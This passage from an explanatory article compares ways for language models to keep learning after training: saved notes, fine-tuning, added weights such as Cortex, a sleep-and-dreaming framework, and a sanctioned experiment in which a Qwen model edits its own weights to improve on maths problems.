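On SQuAD, the framework gained about 4 points over the untrained model without dreaming and 17 with it. The model therefore seems to learn most of the new facts by training on rewritten text, as in SEAL, rather than by passing knowledge between fast and slow blocks. It also has the passage in its context while it dreams, and the reward requires some way of testing the copy, whereas a sleeping brain has neither the original experience nor a set of questions about it.

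The transfer between blocks looks more useful in a test where models had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English, one after the other. Neither language was in the models' training data. A model that relied on its context alone did well on each language separately, but lost most of that ability when it had to learn both. A model with three levels of consolidation did almost as well with both as when it learned each one separately. Ordinary fine-tuning and *Cartridges* each did worse than context alone on at least one language.

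The framework also raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Competition problems require few facts the model doesn't already have, so this gain is in performance rather than knowledge.

Each sleep uses up some new weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building these weights in from the start and keeping them switched off until the model needs them. They compare this to a brain of fixed size forming new connections. Because the supply would be limited, a model that slept often enough would presumably run out.

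### A model that edits its own weights

All of these routes use training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that changes its weights by reasoning about them instead. The researchers gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a program for running code. The software blocked gradients, the calculations that training uses to decide how to change each weight. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to test its ideas.

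In one session, the model learned that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, but that 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping. It then compared its activations at layer 8 for 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones, and found the direction, u, in which they differed on average. It changed two of the layer's matrices by

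W ← W − 0.05·uuᵀW

which removes 5% of whatever each matrix writes in that direction. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In a later session, the model found a simpler and better change, which was to add 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every linear-attention layer. Accuracy rose 6.6 points to 63.8% on 490 problems with eight answers each, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

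In layers of this type, the time-step bias affects how quickly the fixed-size state fades. The model may therefore have improved partly by making its working state fade faster.

The edit carried a better setting from a temporary session into lasting weights, but it added no facts about mathematics or anything else. The same is true of the model's repair of a copy of itself. Researchers had filled eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with noise, which left it unable to solve any problems. The model found the extreme values and capped them, which brought accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The copy still had its knowledge, and the repair let it use much of that knowledge again.

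Fan and colleagues accurately describe a model that keeps improving over eight sessions, but each session started from the original weights, so the edits replaced one another instead of accumulating. In five of the eight sessions, the model chose to change nothing. Model size also mattered a great deal. A model with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

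### Comparing the routes

| Route | Adds facts? | Effect on other abilities | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Yes, outside the model | None on the weights | Delete the note and its sources |
| Fine-tuning on the text | Few, unless the model rewrites it first | Can be severe | Restore the old weights |
| Sparse memory updates | Yes | 11% drop on general questions | Restore the old entries |
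| *Cortex* | Yes, and skills | Slight after 50 facts, larger for some skills | Remove the added weights |
| Sleep framework | Yes, mainly through dreaming | Less forgetting than fine-tuning in the language test | Restore an earlier copy |
| Self-rewriting | No | Better at stopping on maths problems | Reverse the edit |

Notes take little computation to write, but they use up tokens whenever the model reads them. Maintaining them for hundreds of millions of people is also expensive. OpenAI had to cut the computation for dreaming to about a fifth before it could offer the feature to free users.

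Changing the weights takes more computation at the start but usually adds little or none per answer. The self-rewriting sessions with the largest gains each took a few hours on one graphics processor. *Cortex* requires a round of training for every update, and its better version adds 740,000 weights per fact. Fifty facts therefore take 37 million weights, or 74 megabytes at two bytes each, whereas the text of those facts takes about 3 kilobytes. A million facts added one by one would require 740 billion new weights. Adding facts in batches would presumably require far fewer, and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight suggests plenty of room for improvement.

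Changes to the weights are also hard to undo selectively. A developer can restore a saved copy of the model, but loses everything the model has learned since. *Cortex* can keep each fact's weights separate, which makes it easy to remove the latest fact. Removing an older one is riskier, because all the later weights were trained to work alongside it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the difficulty of editing, rolling back and deleting knowledge as a basic drawback of storing it in weights.

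Notes are easier to delete, but it can still take several steps. A user who wants ChatGPT to forget something has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Notes have a clear advantage in keeping each person's information separate. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company whose agents can all read one shared store but write only to a separate store for each user. ChatGPT can limit what it remembers to a single project.

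An operator that trains on customers' documents could give each customer separate added weights to keep one customer's details out of another's answers. But a service can process many requests together partly because they all use the same weights, so separate weights would make the service slower or more expensive to run. An edit like the change to the time-step bias doesn't need separate weights, because it changes only one number, which can hardly reveal a detail such as a customer's allergy.

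### Are good notes enough?

Several researchers think lasting competence requires changes to the weights. Karpathy told Patel that the lack of continual learning is one reason companies can't yet treat AI agents as employees: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." ChatGPT had been saving notes for 18 months by then, so he presumably wanted more than notes. Behrouz and colleagues argue that whatever a model learns in its context is lost unless it moves into more stable weights. Fan and colleagues go further and describe the separation between training and use as a limitation of current tools.

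Zhang and colleagues argue more specifically that a search for notes works only if something in the request points to the right one. Suppose the mother of the boy with the peanut allergy asks for a satay recipe. The search has to connect satay with peanuts to find the note about his allergy, whereas knowledge in the model's weights could affect the answer without a search. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis. A model may fail to recall what is in its weights, and a system that searches several times as it reasons might find the note anyway.

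The companies that sell assistants have chosen notes for now. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents curated notes as a way for agents to improve over time, and OpenAI calls dreaming a foundation for future memory. In these product descriptions, neither company argues that the weights never need to change.

Experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Lampinen and colleagues give better support for notes. In these experiments, models generally drew better inferences from new facts in the prompt than from facts edited or trained into their weights.

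*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a middle position, in which an agent first saves its experiences as text, where it can test and summarise them, and then trains the reliable ones into small sets of added weights. If the weights are wrong, the agent would write that knowledge out as text again and correct it. This seems sensible, because a mistake is much easier to fix in a note than in the weights.

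For facts about a particular person or company, notes currently seem better than changing the weights. Notes take little computation, people can read and correct them, and their owner keeps control of them. The case for changing the weights is stronger for abilities that are hard to write down. Someone can learn the rules of Kalamang grammar from a book and still be unable to follow a conversation. The test with two languages supports this view, but it compared the sleep framework with a model that had the language material in its context, not with one that could keep and revise its own notes.

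A fairer test would give several copies of a model the same months of work and the same total amount of computation, including any used to reread notes. One copy would keep notes, another would train on its experience, and a third would do both. The copies would then get new tasks whose wording didn't reveal which past experience was relevant. If the copy that only kept notes stopped improving while the others continued, Karpathy and Behrouz and colleagues would have a strong case. If it kept up, changing the weights might mainly be a way to use fewer tokens.

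A smaller version of this test would be easy to run on self-rewriting. Someone could leave the 27-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged and add a line to its prompt telling it to answer as soon as it has a result. If accuracy rose by 6.6 points, the added instruction would have been enough, without changing the weights.
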